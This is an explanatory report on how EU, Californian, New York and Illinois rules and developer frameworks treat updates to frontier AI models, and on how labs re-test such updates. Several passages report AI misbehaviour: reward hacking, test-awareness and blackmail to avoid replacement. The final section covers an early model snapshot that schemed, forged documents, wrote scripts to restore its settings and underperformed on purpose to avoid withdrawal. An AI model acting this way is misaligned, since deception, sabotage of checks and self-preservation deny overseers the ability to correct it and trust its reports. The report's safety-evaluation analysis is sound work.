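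The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the developer did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This definition is part of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It does not determine when the developer of a general-purpose model has to test again.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* how a developer can meet Article 55, including what to do when a model changes. They were among the independent experts the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting, and their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* describes the Code as voluntary. A developer that signs the Code promises to follow it, while one that does not must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.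 Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a signatory has obeyed the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to the Act and not the Code, so if a signatory skipped a re-assessment that the Code called for, the Commission would still have to find that the company had breached the Act. But the signatory would have lost its most convenient proof of compliance, and the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code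 into account when it sets a fine.

### When a model report must be updated

Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory to the Code carries out a full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process. It identifies the risks, analyses each one (partly through model evaluations) and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It then describes the process in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

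The Code does not name a checkpoint on which the evaluations must run. It deals with later changes mainly through what the report has to contain:

- a justification of why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for gains in capability after the assessment and for ability that the testers failed to elicit
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold
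- a general description of how the developer intends to develop the model further over the next six months

In the earlier cyber example, with a threshold of 60 and an allowance of 8 points for later training, the developer could write that its justification fails if the model scores above 52. A later score of 53 would then invalidate the justification, without any argument about whether the gain was significant. But the Code does not require numerical conditions, so a developer could also write much vaguer ones.

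A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds. The first is that one of the listed conditions has come true. The second is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances (the tools and access it has), for example because the developer has trained the model further, given it more tools or let it use more computation. The third is that people have started to use the model in materially different ways or to build it into other systems. The fourth is a serious incident or a near miss. The fifth is that new developments have shown that the old tests were a poor guide, or have greatly improved on them.

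This list covers more than the developers' own rules. A Pro setting that gives unchanged weights more computation could require an update, and so could the discovery of a better elicitation method, even if the model has not changed. Changes in behaviour also count. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before the Code existed, but the Code now includes public mental health among the risks that signatories must consider, though it is arguable whether flattery could ever amount to a systemic risk.

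If the developer deliberately changed the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change in the EU. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most risks, so an update planned for release in a few days could take a month if it needs the full process.

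The developer may, however, reuse any parts of its earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". For example, a company that had modified its model only by training it further on programming might keep its biology results and repeat the cyber tests. The Code gives no criteria for deciding whether an old result is still appropriate, and the developer has to justify reusing it.

The AI Office does not have to approve the update. The signatory sends it the revised report within five business days of confirming the report internally. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can take up to 15 business days, as long as it provides an interim report without delay. Users may therefore have the modified model before the AI Office has the full report.

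### The six-month review

A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. The report must draw on the results of the full process, although the developer can again reuse parts that are still appropriate. This is stricter than Anthropic's timetable for Risk Reports, which requires documentation of evaluations but not a new assessment.

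The Code lets the developer skip the update in three cases: if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the developer has identified.

The exception for a coming release prevents wasted work on a model that its developer is about to supersede. But the older model may stay in service long afterwards, and it may no longer be among the company's most capable models once a more capable one is on sale. The six-month duty would then no longer apply to it, though the developer would still have a duty to respond to a material change.

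Under both the six-month update and the rule on material change, the model is compared with its last report, so small gains add up until the developer updates the report.

### Models that count as similarly safe or safer

Under Appendix 2.2 of the Code, a developer can avoid some of the work by comparing a model with a "safe reference model". The developer must know the reference model well, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have completed the full process, with a Model Report that the AI Office has received, unless it was already on the market before the Code came out in July 2025.

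Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for the comparison, which the developer applies separately to each risk:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant, light-weight benchmarks, all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to those of the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
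3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk has risen.

A sufficiently wide safety margin has to cover measurement uncertainty because scores vary by chance. Suppose a developer compares two equally capable models on five independent benchmarks. Ignoring ties, the new model has an even chance of scoring higher on each, so the chance that it scores higher on none is one in 32. A developer that applied the second condition literally would therefore nearly always reject an unchanged model. In practice, the outcome depends on the margin of error, for which the Code gives no figure. The Code also does not require a non-inferiority test, which would show how large a rise the data can rule out.

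The developer of a qualifying model does not have to complete the six-month update, obtain an independent external evaluation, or publish a summary of its Model Report. It must still update the report after a material change. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

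It is less clear whether a company could use model A as the reference for B and then B as the reference for C. A reference model must have completed the full process, which suggests that B would not qualify if it had skipped parts of it. That is the safer reading, because otherwise each new model could be slightly more dangerous than the last without getting the full assessment.

### Lighter tests at trigger points

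The Code also requires signatories to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. These do not have to meet the standards for the full process. The developer chooses the trigger points for running them, which can be based on elapsed time, training computation, stage of development, the number or kind of users, computation used when the model runs, or new tools. If the results are worrying, the developer has to assess the model more thoroughly.

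These tests help with the circularity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires capability tests for an update only if someone already suspects a large gain. A signatory with sensible trigger points would discover some gains that nobody had suspected. The weakness is that the developer sets the trigger points. It must describe and justify them in the safety framework it gives to the AI Office, but the Code sets no minimum frequency and does not require a test after every change to the weights.

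### OpenAI's reading of the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the public summary of the framework the Code requires and the company's framework under California law. It commits OpenAI to updating a Model Report, after a risk assessment, if the grounds for accepting the model's risks have been materially undermined. Its first example is that "the model's capabilities materially change through further post-training". It also mentions serious incidents and new uses that materially increase risk.

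The wording follows the Code closely, but several differences favour the company.

| Subject | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Provide an updated report, unless an exception applies | Determine whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
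| Exception for a coming release | The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month | OpenAI plans to do so |
| Lighter tests | Signatories "will" run them at trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

Adding "materially" has some practical justification, because almost any training changes a model's abilities a little and the Code's exception would rarely apply if read literally. But OpenAI's version also omits propensities and affordances. A model that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable would qualify for OpenAI's exception but not the Code's, although the change might still be a reason for an immediate update.

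The last difference is harder to defend, because the Code requires signatories to run lighter tests and lets them choose only when. OpenAI does list the release of an updated model as a possible trigger point, and such a test would be useful then. The full framework that OpenAI must give to the AI Office may contain firmer commitments than the public summary.

The Code also requires a developer's risk tiers to include at least one that the model has not reached. Astra has already reached Critical, the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three cyber tiers, and the third covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If Astra belongs in that tier, as its Critical designation suggests, OpenAI would need to add a fourth tier to comply with the Code.

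### California

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model trained with 9.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is not covered, but another 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup> and make it a frontier model.

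A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

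The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers do not have to write down a criterion.

SB 53 also does not prescribe tests for a modified model. The report summarises assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework, so the law does not require a new assessment after a modification unless the framework does. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to comply with its framework or to publish a required report. A trigger rule that was only a promise can therefore become enforceable if the developer puts it in the framework covered by the law.

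OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as that document, and describes the Preparedness Framework as a place for practices that may go beyond legal requirements. Breaking the Preparedness Framework's rule on incremental updates would therefore probably not, by itself, violate SB 53. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no separate test for "substantially modified". Its rule on updating reports would be a natural substitute, but OpenAI limits that rule to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI generally sells the same models in the US and Europe, so it may consider the European criteria sufficient, but the document does not make this explicit.

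SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that presented results from an early checkpoint as results for the released version could breach this rule if the two differed in an important way. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer with good evidence that the two were similar would probably comply.

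Updates that only employees use don't require a transparency report, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. But large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), uses California's phrase "substantially modified" and, like California's law, does not define it.

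The two laws differ in ways that could matter for updates. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" deciding which models count as substantially modified. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" that decision, which would make it harder to omit a criterion. New York's maximum penalty also rises to $3 million for violations after the first. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, so it might later define "substantially modified".

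Illinois adopted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It too requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law's definitions closely follow those in the California and New York laws. Neither of those laws defines "substantially modified", so the Illinois law probably doesn't either.

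Illinois adds an outside check. Each year, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor to examine their internal controls and whether they have substantially complied with the law, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect and 1 January 2028 as the date for the audits. An auditor could ask for a list of the past year's updates and check whether the company had applied its own criterion to each, including those that nobody referred for review. But the auditor does not have to test the model, so a company that faithfully followed a weak criterion might well pass.

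Federal rules may eventually replace parts of the Illinois law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must designate any federal requirements on risk mitigation and audits that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and complying with those would satisfy the state requirements.

### One update under each set of rules

Suppose a large developer releases a model and sends the AI Office its Model Report on 1 March. In June it gives the model two more weeks of reinforcement learning, which raises the model's score on the cyber test by 5 points. The threshold is still 60, and the developer's justification still allows 8 points for later gains.

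If the score rises from 40 to 45, it remains well below 52, so the original justification holds and the Code does not require a full assessment before release. The developer would have learned of the rise from a lighter test if it had made the end of a training run one of its trigger points. If the score rises from 50 to 55, it is still below the threshold, but adding the allowance now gives 63, so the justification fails. A signatory must then complete a new assessment and update its report before releasing the model in the EU. The duties differ even though both rises are 5 points, because they depend on the argument for safety as well as the size of the change.

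The next date for the model that reached 45 is 1 September, six months after the report. If the model is still among the developer's most capable, the exception for unchanged models no longer applies under the Code's wording, because the model's capabilities have changed. The developer could instead claim that the new version is similarly safe to the March one, arguing that 5 points is a minor increase with no material effect on the risk. To support that claim, it would need benchmark results for every risk it had identified, including biology. Under OpenAI's wording, the developer could simply conclude that the capabilities had not materially changed.

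In the three states, the threshold and the allowance matter only if the developer's framework uses them. If the framework treats any further reinforcement learning as a substantial modification, the developer publishes a report when it releases the update. If the framework counts only changes that take a model across a threshold, neither version of the update requires a report. A series of such updates could then add 15 or 20 points without a report, unless the framework measures the total change since the last report. None of the state laws clearly requires a framework to do that.

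| Rules | New tests before release | New report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, without the Code | No specific rule; the general duty to evaluate and reduce risk applies | No specific rule |
| Code of Practice, score of 45 | Lighter tests, if the developer has set a trigger point there | By 1 September, unless an exception applies |
| Code of Practice, score of 55 | Full assessment, reusing the parts that are still appropriate | Before release |
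| California | Only those in the developer's framework | By the time of release, if the framework counts the change as substantial |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California | As in California, unless the state adopts more specific rules |
| Illinois, from 2027 | As in California | As in California, with annual audits of compliance from 2028 |

A rise of 5 points on a test of 100 tasks may also be due to chance. The Code requires statistical care in the full assessment but exempts the lighter tests, which would usually come first. Chance could therefore lead a developer to begin a month of unnecessary work or to miss a real gain.

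## Testing only part of the suite again

To check quickly whether an update has made a model more dangerous, a developer can repeat some of the original tests, usually the automated ones, and rely on old results for the rest. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes such a partial re-test for Claude Opus 4.1, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have treated later updates in a similar way. The old results often include ones that took experts weeks to produce, so the reliability of a partial re-test depends heavily on whether the quick tests would detect a change that the experts would have noticed.

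### Designing a partial re-test

The developer first chooses which tests to repeat, considering both their cost and whether their scores can still change. A test is called saturated if the old version answered nearly every question correctly, because a better model will get almost the same score. Very hard tests can also miss improvement, since a model may get much further into a task than its predecessor did and still fail it. The most informative tests are those on which the old version succeeded perhaps half the time. Some of the chosen tests should cover the skills that the new training was meant to improve, and others should cover unrelated skills, because training often has side effects.

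Comparing the update with the previous version shows how much has changed, but small gains can add up unnoticed over several updates unless developers also compare each one with a fixed threshold. Developers also compare an update with a stronger model that they have already tested in full. If they judged the stronger model acceptable, and the update is no better at anything relevant, the update should be acceptable too. They have to compare each dangerous skill separately, since a model that is weaker on average may still be better at one of them. The two models also need similar users, because approval of a model for a few vetted partners is weaker evidence about a model that anyone can use.

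Whichever comparison it chooses, the developer should run both models through the same version of the test instead of copying scores from an old system card. While testing Opus 4.1, Anthropic found that Opus 4's correct score on a test of cheating at programming tasks was 19%, not the published 5%. Opus 4.1 scored 18%, so anyone relying on the published figure would have thought that cheating had more than tripled.

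Revising a test can mislead in the same way even when nobody has made a mistake. In 2026, Anthropic updated its software for a virology test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old software. With the new software, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, which reversed their order.

The developer should also decide in advance what result would make it run the full set of tests. In the cyber example, it could call the experts back whenever an update scored above 52. Without such a rule, the developer decides whether a score matters only after seeing it, when an approaching launch date may make it more willing to accept a harmless explanation.

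Even a well-designed partial re-test misses faults that the repeated tests do not measure, as OpenAI's launch tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. It is also weak at assessing qualities that people judge better than automated graders do, such as whether a laboratory plan would work in practice.

### Quick tests checked by slow ones

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides testing in this way. Its Scalable Evaluations are automated tests of skills that stand in for a dangerous ability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. Deep Dives are slower investigations meant to check whether the automated tests are right. They can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies in biology and assessments by outside organisations.

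Suppose experts find that a model that scored 50 on the automated cyber test cannot carry out a realistic attack alone, but that one that scored 65 can. The developer could then justify an indicative threshold of about 60 and clear a later model that scored 45 without another expert study. This works only as long as a given score still corresponds to the same level of real ability.

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group may clear a model without a Deep Dive if its automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds. If only high-scoring models get Deep Dives, the results can reveal that an automated test overstates danger, but not that it understates it. Detecting understated danger requires experts to examine some models that the automated tests have cleared. OpenAI promises "periodic" Deep Dives to validate the automated tests, but the framework sets no interval and does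 not require any of them to cover a low-scoring model.

The indicative thresholds also vary in usefulness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives a threshold of 36.4% for a test of finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols. That was the 80th-percentile score among the 12 experts with PhDs whom OpenAI tested. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI runs at low reasoning effort, scored below it. But every model in the card beat the median expert's 22.1% on a virology test, so exceeding that baseline no longer indicates anything new.

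### The re-test of Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, three months after Opus 4, and described it as an incremental improvement. Opus 4.1 met neither the fourfold nor the six-month condition in Anthropic's policy at the time, so the company concluded that it did not have to run new evaluations. It voluntarily ran automated evaluations anyway, to track the model's abilities and check its assumptions.

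The tests of harmful requests were in English only, and each covered a single answer. Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly 98.76% of the time, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. It refused harmless requests 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.05% for Opus 4, a difference within the margin of error. The two models were about equally likely to help with malicious programming and computer use, and about equally vulnerable to prompt injection.

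Anthropic expected the two models to behave alike because of how it had built Opus 4.1, so it looked mainly for large, unexpected shifts. An auditing program built on Opus 4 held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, based on 290 written scenarios. Each conversation lasted 24 to 64 turns, and most explored extreme situations, such as a user seeking nuclear weapons or a chance for the model to alter its own safeguards. The auditor scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on eight criteria.

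The clearest difference was in cooperation with egregious misuse, which fell by roughly 25%, measured as the share of conversations scoring above 5. Signs that the model suspected a test rose slightly, which concerned Anthropic because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In a separate scenario where blackmail was the model's only way to avoid replacement, the two models did not differ significantly.

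Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the same average rate of reward hacking, though Opus 4.1 did slightly worse on some tests. On programming problems where models often cheat, a classifier flagged 12% of the solutions by Opus 4.1 and 9% of those by Opus 4. In one training environment, the rate fell from 15% for Opus 4 to 10% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to cheat in ordinary use.

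When testing for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic left out expert red-teaming, studies with human participants and tests that were already saturated. It also skipped its survey of employees who use the model and one of its two suites of AI research tasks, and did not ask its government partners to test the update before release. The table gives some scores from the tests it ran.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Level of concern |
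|---|---|---|---|
| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 | Not given |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | Not given |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | Not given |
| Hard software problems solved, of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 | 21 |
| Text-based reinforcement learning, best score | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 2.993 times | 2.837 times | 4 times |
| Writing a compiler, basic tests passed | 64.44% | 74.4% | Not given |
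| Writing a compiler, advanced tests passed | 9.44% | 6.81% | Not given |
| Hacking challenges solved, of 35 | 16 | 18 | No formal threshold |

### What the re-test established

Bad responses to the harmful requests that Anthropic tested fell by more than half, and the margins of error do not overlap, so the improvement on those requests is real. The tests would not have revealed a weakness confined to French or Arabic.

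The audit suited its purpose, since a large change in behaviour would probably have shown up somewhere in more than a thousand long conversations, but it could more easily have missed a narrow fault. Four conversations from one scenario resemble one another, so the 1,160 transcripts provide less evidence than 1,160 independent conversations would. An auditor built on Opus 4 may also share blind spots with a model descended from Opus 4. Sycophancy was not among the eight criteria, and Anthropic reported only that it "appears to be present to a similar degree" in both models.

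The capability results make a sudden leap unlikely, but they are too noisy to provide much evidence about smaller changes. Of seven measures in the AI research suite, six were worse for Opus 4.1. If the models were equally able and the measures independent, six or more would be worse for Opus 4.1 about one time in sixteen. Chance may well explain the result, especially because several of the scores record the best of many attempts, which vary more than averages. But if the best score on a task can fall by a third with no change in ability, an equally large gain could easily go unnoticed. The creative biology scores are also imprecise. Anthropic gives a margin of 0.09 on each of the two scores, and if these are 95% intervals, the data are compatible with a rise of about 0.14.

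The software result deserved more attention than it got. Opus 4.1 solved 1.8 more problems than Opus 4 and was still 2.6 short of the threshold, so two more gains of that size would cross it.

Outside partners had helped Anthropic set a lower bound for each of six computational biology tasks. A model that scores below the bound clearly cannot do the task. Opus 4.1, like Opus 4, scored below it on four of the tasks. It did not on the other two, so those tests alone could not rule out the ability. The addendum also does not give a score at which Anthropic would have brought its experts back.

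The finding that Opus 4.1 was well below the next danger level therefore rests mostly on the work that experts and outside partners had done on Opus 4. That was a reasonable basis because the update was released three months later, showed no sign of a jump in capability, and had strong safeguards already in place. The same work would have been a poor basis for judging a fifth or sixth update in the series.

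### Precautionary classification

Those safeguards were the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which Anthropic's policy required for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons such as pathogens. Anthropic had released Opus 4 under them as a precaution, without establishing that the model had that ability. It did the same for Opus 4.1, so the re-test concentrated on ruling out ASL-4, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes.

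Precautionary classification means treating a model as above a threshold without first establishing that it has crossed it. A developer that does this gains little from testing again for that threshold, because a positive result would not change how it treats the model. It can instead test for the next threshold and check whether the safeguards work. This avoids the most testing when a model is near a threshold. In the cyber example, a developer whose model scored 55 would need more than a thousand attempts per version to show that an update had not gained 5 points. It can avoid all of these attempts by installing the safeguards for models above 60, although they would block some legitimate requests.

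GPT-5.5 Instant shows how testing safeguards can be useful. It was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and cybersecurity. The evidence for the biology rating was mixed, since the model scored below the expert baseline on both open-ended tests of laboratory protocols. OpenAI still tested its safeguards on the new model. On the hardest artificial prompts about biology, training alone prevented a harmful answer 48.1% of the time, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, the slower model in the same family.

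OpenAI then reran the tests with its automated monitors switched on, and the rates rose to 92.3% and 94.9%. The monitors were therefore stopping about 85% of the harmful answers that the Instant model's training had not prevented. Under its framework, OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards with little further stress-testing. Reusing the monitors worked fairly well here, but OpenAI would have missed a large regression if it had also assumed that GPT-5.5's trained refusals carried over.

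A precautionary label can also hide changes in a model's capabilities. It records a decision about safeguards rather than a measurement of what the model can do, so it provides no baseline for the next update. The safeguards can therefore become inadequate as the model improves, as could happen when a model moves from OpenAI's High level toward Critical.

The tests for the lower threshold also tend to deteriorate. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic now calls that threshold CB-1, which covers help with known weapons, and the next one CB-2, which covers help with new ones. In May 2026, Anthropic said it had worked on improving its CB-2 tests rather than its CB-1 tests because it already applies CB-1 protections by default to new models at the public frontier. One of the neglected tests checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade the screening systems of gene synthesis companies.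 Its grading was unreliable, and by September Anthropic planned to retire it. Focusing on the more dangerous ability makes sense, but the quality of the CB-1 safeguards still depends on knowing how much a new model could help an attacker.

### The updates of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to repeat quite different parts of their test suites in 2026. In the table, an uplift trial is a study of how much a model improves what people can do.

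| Update | Main comparison for capability | New tests of dangerous capability | Omitted or inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Four automated tests in biology, three in cybersecurity | Tests of AI self-improvement |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Claude Mythos Preview | Automated tests in biology and cybersecurity | Expert red-teaming, uplift trials, chemical weapons red-teaming, staff survey |
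| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 5 | Automated tests, expert red-teaming, uplift trials, outside testing by METR | Automated AI research tasks |

Anthropic had compared Opus 4.1 with its predecessor, but the two updates from May mostly relied on conclusions about a stronger model. For GPT-5.5 Instant, this worked well in cybersecurity. OpenAI ran the cyber tests at the highest reasoning effort, although users get a low setting. The model completed 10 of 13 simulated network attacks, and GPT-5.5 Thinking completed the same 10 and two more. GPT-5.5 Instant failed one attack that GPT-5.4 Thinking had completed, but it completed two that GPT-5.4 Thinking had failed, so a developer that assumed it could do no more than GPT-5.4 Thinking would have been wrong about those two kinds of attack.

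OpenAI did not test GPT-5.5 Instant for AI self-improvement because it was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of general intelligence. That reasoning is probably right, but the system card attributes its conclusion about self-improvement to "evaluations of final checkpoints", which is hard to reconcile with having run no such tests. OpenAI did repeat its behavior tests, which found that GPT-5.5 Instant handled requests for gore and for prohibited sexual content worse than GPT-5.3 Instant did, and the declines were statistically significant.

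The evaluation of Opus 4.8 relied more on earlier results. Anthropic had tested Claude Mythos Preview with expert red-teaming and uplift trials and found that the model did not reach CB-2. It judged Opus 4.8 to be no more capable in the relevant ways, so it ran automated tests and applied the same conclusion to the new model. It inferred the chemical weapons result from biology tests and one organic chemistry test.

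Two of the automated biology results were exceptions, with Opus 4.8 scoring higher than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 evaded DNA screening for seven of ten pathogens, and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believed that the grading script had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was also slightly better at predicting how RNA sequences would perform. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.786 with the measured values, compared with 0.768 for Mythos Preview. To explain this result, Anthropic added an analysis of only the most promising sequences, since those are the ones a laboratory would develop. On these, the correlation was −0.029 for Opus 4.8 and 0.214 for Mythos Preview.

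Both explanations are plausible, and the second is convincing. But Anthropic offered them for results that contradicted its premise, and it had set no rule in advance for which contradictions would lead to further testing. A result that favoured the premise would probably have received less scrutiny. The premise also failed in an area outside the company's scaling policy. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, pointed out that a version of Opus 4.8 without refusals was better than Mythos Preview at running an influence campaign.

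Another difficulty was that Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected partners but released Opus 4.8 to everyone. It therefore added two risks to its misalignment analysis: that the model might undermine research at other AI developers, and that it might undermine decisions in major governments. It concluded that the overall risk remained very low. In July, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, which the public could already use. It found Opus 5 no more capable overall, which makes the comparison easier to defend.

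The September update advanced the frontier again, although its name suggests a change as small as Opus 4.1, so Anthropic brought the experts back. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one set of weights with different safeguards, and they succeeded Mythos 5, which Anthropic had called the most capable model it had ever trained. Biology red-teamers gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for the help it provided, and those who had tested both models rated it equal to or below Mythos 5. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in language models, spent 16 hours designing defences against an engineered crop disease. METR's findings on automated AI research agreed with Anthropic's view that the risk was low.

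Even so, the repetition was incomplete. The human-run tests generally used an earlier snapshot without refusals, and Anthropic dropped its automated AI research tasks because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It based its conclusion in that area on internal measures of research speed and on employees' experience working with the model.

### The arguments for and against

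The main argument for partial re-testing is the pace of releases. Opus 4.8 came out about six weeks after Opus 4.7. Mowshowitz attributes most of the shortening of the gap between releases to developers shipping small improvements they would once have held back. If every such release needed a month of expert testing, the experts would spend most of their time confirming what they had found the month before. When Anthropic tried to run the full suite every three months, the quality of its tests suffered. Repeating the quick tests on every update and saving the experts for large advances lets a developer check often for warning signs and still have time for careful work.

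Tests that need few resources also find real faults. OpenAI's safeguard tests found faults in GPT-5.5 Instant, and Anthropic's prompt injection tests showed that Opus 4.8 was less robust than its predecessor in several settings. Anthropic believes its safeguards close the gap in practice, but Mowshowitz called the results for computer use "a full dealbreaker". He suspects the cause was Anthropic's decision to remove some training on adversarial situations because that training had made Opus 4.7 less honest. Fixing one fault may therefore have created another, which the old model's results could not have revealed.

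Mowshowitz accepted the reasoning for Opus 4.8 but regretted the lack of manual tests, because he thinks developers need the practice and good habits. He also warned that a developer might double count by holding back its strongest model as too dangerous, then citing that model's existence as a reason to take fewer precautions with the next one. He did not think this had happened with Opus 4.8, since he believed that only its cyber abilities had kept Mythos Preview from general release.

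The more serious objection is that automated tests may not measure the weaknesses that keep a model below a threshold. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview to be below the CB-2 threshold because of its limitations in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. Experts had observed these weaknesses directly. An update that fixed them would make the model much more dangerous, but might barely change its score on a test of virology knowledge.

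One test of Opus 4.8 did involve judgement. The model had to predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly, and in some runs it could use training data from a different variety of the virus, which could mislead it. With that data and a general protein database available, Opus 4.8 scored 0.746, down from 0.798 without either. Mythos Preview's score fell only from 0.837 to 0.833. This supports Anthropic's view that Opus 4.8 did not have better scientific judgement than Mythos Preview.

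By September, however, the results of the same test conflicted with the experts' findings. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 had shown effective scientific judgement when given the misleading data, but the expert red-teamers reported poor strategic judgement, overconfident plans and order-of-magnitude scaling errors. Anthropic relied on the experts' more reassuring findings when it decided that the model had not reached CB-2. It described the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for models of this class.

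A partial re-test is weakest when the original verdict depended on a flaw that only people had noticed. The developer could repeat all the expert work, or have a few of the red-teamers who tested the earlier model spend a day or two checking the new one for that flaw. The biologists who compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 did something similar as part of a much larger exercise. For a model like Opus 4.8, a comparison like theirs would have been more useful than another automated benchmark.

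## Outside testers and early versions

The experts whose findings a partial re-test relies on often work outside the company, and they may have tested an earlier version than the one it releases. Developers involve them early, as they do with their own slow tests, because the work takes weeks and early findings can still influence the product. But the outside results then describe a version that users will never have, and they may not hold for the released one.

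Giving outside testers an early checkpoint does not always leave much time to act on their results before release. In February 2025, OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release, according to a METR note that Longterm Wiki has preserved. METR's results were therefore for an outdated version, and OpenAI had only days to respond to them.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

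Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for sabotage and deception that its own tests might have missed, and gave it an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Most of Apollo's tests were for scheming, the covert pursuit of hidden aims. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card, Apollo found more strategic deception in this snapshot than in any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo questioned it afterwards. It could also underperform on purpose when its prompt suggested that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

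Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes the most extreme case, a test involving a fictional farming company. The snapshot forged a legal commitment to animal welfare, invented signatories, and wrote scripts to keep restoring its preferred settings. One script contained an error, so the scheme would probably have failed. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe, but advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally.

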